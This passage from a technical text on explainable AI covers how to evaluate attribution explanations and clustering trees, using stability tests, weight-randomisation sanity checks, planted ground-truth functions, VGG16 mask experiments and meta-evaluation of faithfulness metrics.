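An evaluator can also wrongly reject an explanation because it changed when the prediction didn't. To show this, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, built a two-stage sentiment classifier. The first stage selects about 20% of the words, and the second classifies the sentence using only those words, so the selection shows what the prediction relied on. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the prediction but changed the selection. With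 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a rewording in which the classifier selected none of the originally selected words or their synonyms. With 20% replaced, the share was 50.5%. An accurate explanation of those predictions would have to change with the selection. The search was for worst cases, so ordinary rewordings probably have less effect.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) views stability more favourably. It argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones even when an evaluation's goal is ill-defined, because some findings should hold across different interpretations. However, a tree that added the brightest pixels first would probably be very robust to small attacks, even though it wouldn't depend on the network at all.

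Stability tests are easier to interpret when they don't change the network's behaviour. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* defines stability by what happens when someone repeats or modifies the explanation procedure, and distinguishes it from fidelity. A researcher can rebuild a tree with new random samples, or change the input in a way that barely affects the network's output on any deletion pattern. If the groups change anyway, they partly reflect the procedure. Stable groups show that the procedure is repeatable, but they may still be wrong.

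### Randomised networks and random trees

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on heat maps for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. In a separate test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

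The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Its heat maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a network. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how they compared the heat maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had random weights, and the rank correlation with the original heat map stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

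The same issue arises with a clustering tree, because its shape, merge order and signed scores may respond differently. A hierarchy taken from grammar or visible edges would keep its shape whatever the weights were. Contextual decomposition can also produce scores that don't depend on the weights. If black pixels have the value zero, a group of them starts with $\beta = 0$, and every rule keeps it at 0. All the black background pixels of a digit would therefore tie at 0 even in a random network, so part of ACD's structure could come from the image alone.

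Later work disputed what randomisation proves. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version that starts at the top layer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights. But it suggests that random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, which alone could change a heat map.

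*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task can confound the randomisation test. For example, if every picture shows one object on a plain background, an accurate heat map and an edge detector both mark the object. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects and trains each network to classify only one of them. On these pictures, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer the gradient. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* still uses the test, reporting the rank correlation between explanations of the original network and a randomised one alongside its deletion and insertion scores.

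A heat map can pass this test without explaining anything about the network. For example, a heat map of random numbers generated with the network's weights as the seed would change completely when the weights changed.

Random trees provide a control for the choice of groups. Two random trees for a five-word phrase share, on average, one of their three groups, not counting single words and the whole phrase. Two methods that agree on only one group in three therefore agree no more than chance would predict.

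A researcher can also check whether a tree predicts the network's outputs better than random trees do. For "not very good", the two trees that join neighbouring words had mean squared errors of 1.13 and 1.63 with build-up scores. ACD produces the tree with the error of 1.63 when it explains the predicted class, so it does worse on this phrase than choosing between them at random, which gives an average error of 1.38. One phrase doesn't establish a general weakness, but if a method can't beat random trees over many sentences, its choice of groups adds nothing to the scores. Groups that do beat random trees are useful for predicting those outputs, though they may not be useful for another purpose.

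### Planted answers

Researchers can check whether an explanation is correct by testing the explanation method on a function whose structure they know. The two-object pictures allow this check for image regions, because only one object determines the label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs correct explanations for binary images, time series and tables, and measures how closely each method's scores match them. It covers feature importance, but a clustering tree needs a test with planted interactions.

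A network trained on data that follow a known rule may learn a different rule. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, warn that the supposed correct explanations in artificial datasets may not reflect how a model makes its decisions. With ten binary features, a researcher can check the network against the rule on all 1,024 inputs. Writing the rule directly into the weights of a small network is safer still.

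Even a known function may have no single correct tree. The table shows the build-up interactions for four functions of features that are either 0 or 1.

| Function | $x_1, x_2$ | $x_2, x_3$ | $x_1, x_3$ | Right first merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Either of two pairs |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three at once |
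| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Only $2x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a single correct tree. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, $x_2$ interacts equally with $x_1$ and $x_3$, but a tree can pair it with only one of them. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ has an effect only when all three features are present, so an algorithm that merges two groups at a time has to create a meaningless intermediate group. In the sum, no features interact, so every group is arbitrary. A fair test would accept either pair for $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ and wouldn't penalise a method for its choice of groups in the last two cases.

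The test also depends on what a group is supposed to mean. For $2x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the occlusion interaction is −3 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and −1 for each of the other pairs. A tree that joins the pair with the highest value therefore starts with the wrong features if a group should contain features that depend on each other for their effect. Occlusion interactions are higher for features that can replace each other, as in the four-input example, and this function has no such features. A planted test therefore requires one part of a success criterion, namely which of these two kinds of features a group should contain.

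A method may also find the right groups by luck. A tree for $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ should pair $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$, and one in 15 random trees does. If only neighbours can merge, one in five does. Researchers therefore need to test the method on many planted functions. If it uses contextual decomposition, they also need several networks for each function, because the scores can differ between networks that give identical outputs. Success on small functions doesn't guarantee success on a trained network, where thousands of interactions may overlap.

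### Masks from a sparse oblique tree

Researchers can test a proxy for a trained network by using it to predict the effect of a change inside the network, then making the change and comparing the result with the prediction. Hada and colleagues did this with a sparse oblique tree, a type of decision tree, as the proxy for the upper layers of VGG16.

They fine-tuned VGG16 on 16 classes of photographs and used the 8,192 neurons in its last convolutional layer as the tree's inputs. A standard decision tree tests one input at each node, while an oblique tree tests a weighted sum. An image with activations $\mathbf{z}$ goes right if $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z} + b \ge 0$ and left otherwise, until it reaches a leaf labelled with a class. Training minimises

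$$\sum_n L\bigl(y_n, T(\mathbf{z}_n)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert_1$$

where $y_n$ is the correct class of image $n$, $T(\mathbf{z}_n)$ is the tree's answer, and $L$ penalises wrong answers. The other sum runs over the decision nodes and pushes most of their weights to zero. The algorithm starts with random weights and works through the nodes repeatedly from the bottom up. Each leaf takes the most common class among the images that reach it. Each decision node becomes a sparse linear classifier that tries to send every image to the child with the lower loss.

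Hada and colleagues say that clustering trees lack a stated objective like this one. However, like Zhang and colleagues' objective, it rewards agreement with the correct labels instead of the network's answers. Hada and colleagues consider the two kinds of agreement equivalent because the network, VGG16, misclassified only 0.2% of the training images. But it misclassified 6.79% of the test images, so a tree's test error doesn't measure its agreement with the network. They show separately that the tree and the network usually agree.

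The tree's weights show which neurons to change. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, and the constants $b$ are close to zero. If a researcher sets every neuron with a positive weight at a node to zero, the weighted sum can't be positive, so every image goes left. To send all images to one class, Hada and colleagues follow the path from the root to that class's leaf, set to zero every neuron that pushes images off the path, and add small positive amounts to neurons that keep images on it. This pattern of changes, called a mask, works in the tree by construction, so the test is to apply it inside VGG16 and see which class the network's upper layers predict.

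| Mimic | Test error | Masks that send all images to one class |
|---|---|---|
| Oblique tree, 4,423 neurons | 7.6% | Not reported |
| Oblique tree, 1,366 neurons | 7.9% | Worked for all 16 classes |
| Oblique tree, 408 neurons | 9.6% | Not reported |
| Sparse linear classifier | 9.84% | Failed for every class |
| Standard decision tree | 21.2% | Failed |

The sparse linear classifier was almost as accurate as the smallest oblique tree, but its masks failed for every class. A low test error therefore doesn't show that the neurons a mimic uses control the network's answer. The comparison is imperfect because the tree that produced the successful masks was about two percentage points more accurate than the linear classifier. A different rule for choosing neurons from the linear weights might also have worked better.

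Hada and colleagues ran two further controls. First, they grew trees from five random starting points and got very similar results. Second, they mixed all the activations with a rotation, which loses no information but spreads each neuron's signal across all the tree's inputs. A sparse tree's error then rose to 11.3%, which supports their claim that small groups of neurons are linked to particular classes.

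A mask that makes VGG16 classify images as "Siberian husky" shows that the altered activity is enough to produce that classification. It doesn't show that the same neurons were responsible when the network classified an ordinary photograph of a husky, or that the network follows the tree's sequence of decisions. The added positive amounts may also contribute to the result. Hada and colleagues point out that replacing every image's activations with those amounts alone would also make the tree predict that class. A random mask of the same size would help show how much the result depends on the particular neurons.

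This mimic is global, since one tree and one set of masks cover every image. Hada and colleagues also applied the masks to a single photograph from outside the dataset, and VGG16 labelled it a Siberian husky with one mask and a bald eagle with another. To test a local proxy, a researcher would make many different changes to one instance instead of one change to many images. For each change, the researcher would predict the new output from the proxy, then run the network. Equally large changes to features outside the chosen group provide a control, as in the tests of supernodes in language models. As with fidelity scores, the changes must differ from those used to build the proxy.

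### Testing the metrics

All these tests depend on a measure of success, which may itself be faulty. One way to check the measure is to score an explanation known to be bad. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map that can outperform leading methods on existing metrics.

Ju and colleagues made each of three explanation methods rank first by changing how they altered the words in film-review sentences given to BERT. When they deleted the highest-scoring 20% of words, leave-one-out came first. When they replaced those words with likely alternatives from a language model, Marg came first, and Marg calculates its scores by averaging over such alternatives. HEDGE came last in both tests, but it came first when they instead replaced the lowest-scoring words with padding tokens. That procedure resembles HEDGE's scoring rule, which pads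 everything outside a span.

Hedström and colleagues test metrics more systematically with a framework called MetaQuantus. They make small changes to the image or the network's weights, after which a reliable metric should give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. They also make changes large enough to alter the prediction, which should make the scores worse. MetaQuantus combines four results into a mark for the metric between 0 and 1.

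None of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet got a perfect score. Pixel-flipping, a deletion test, scored 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed scores of random sets of features with the effect of removing them, scored 0.48. After small changes, faithfulness correlation gave an explanation method the same rank only about a third of the time, as often as random rankings of the three methods would have. Pixel-flipping kept about 71% of the ranks.

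Even a good metric may be unable to get a perfect mark, though, because one of the four results is an average p-value, which would be about 0.5 if small changes moved the scores up and down at random. Hedström and colleagues also accept that reliability doesn't show whether a metric measures the intended quality. A metric that ignored the explanation and returned the network's confidence would probably get a high mark. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) cites earlier evidence that metrics are unreliable and concludes that faithfulness should not be the only criterion in an evaluation.

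Even exact metrics can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a function of four features. Its output is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations on three metrics. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting those four drops from the explanation's scores. Sufficiency is the drop when only the two highest-scoring features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two features are removed.

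| Feature scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric, and more precise measurement couldn't change that. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle what an explanation claims, which comparisons can test the claim, or how to combine the results. In their view, the use of the explanation has to justify these choices. They examine the notices that US lenders must send to rejected loan applicants, and find that this use justifies some of the choices but leaves others unresolved.

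### Choosing between two trees

Suppose two trees for the same prediction group the features differently. The following procedure combines the tests, starting with the question the trees are meant to answer.

1. **State the question.** Write down which output to explain, which inputs matter, what replaces a missing feature, what a group should mean and how much error is acceptable. If the trees answer different questions, keep the one that answers the stated question.
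2. **Rebuild both trees.** Use new random samples and input changes that barely affect the network's outputs. Disregard groups that don't reappear.
3. **Randomise the network's weights and build the trees again.** If a tree's shape or scores stay the same, don't treat that part as evidence about the network.
4. **Try both methods on planted functions.** Use about as many features as the instance has and the same restrictions on merging. Compare the results with those of random trees.
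5. **Measure fidelity.** Give both trees a rule for predicting outputs, and score them on inputs whose outputs neither tree already contains. Compare them with random trees and with a proxy that has one weight per feature.
6. **Test the trees where they disagree.** Find changes to the instance for which they predict clearly different outputs, record the predictions, and then run the network. Include control changes of the same size.
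7. **If neither tree is clearly better, report the disagreement.** Present the groups they share separately from the groups that appear in only one. If both exceed the acceptable error, use neither.

The two build-up trees for "not very good" show why the last option is necessary. Their predictions differ only for "very good", which one of them already contains, and both are wrong about "not good", the phrase left when "very" is deleted. Someone who wants to know the effect of that deletion should reject both and use a proxy that includes the interaction between "not" and "good".
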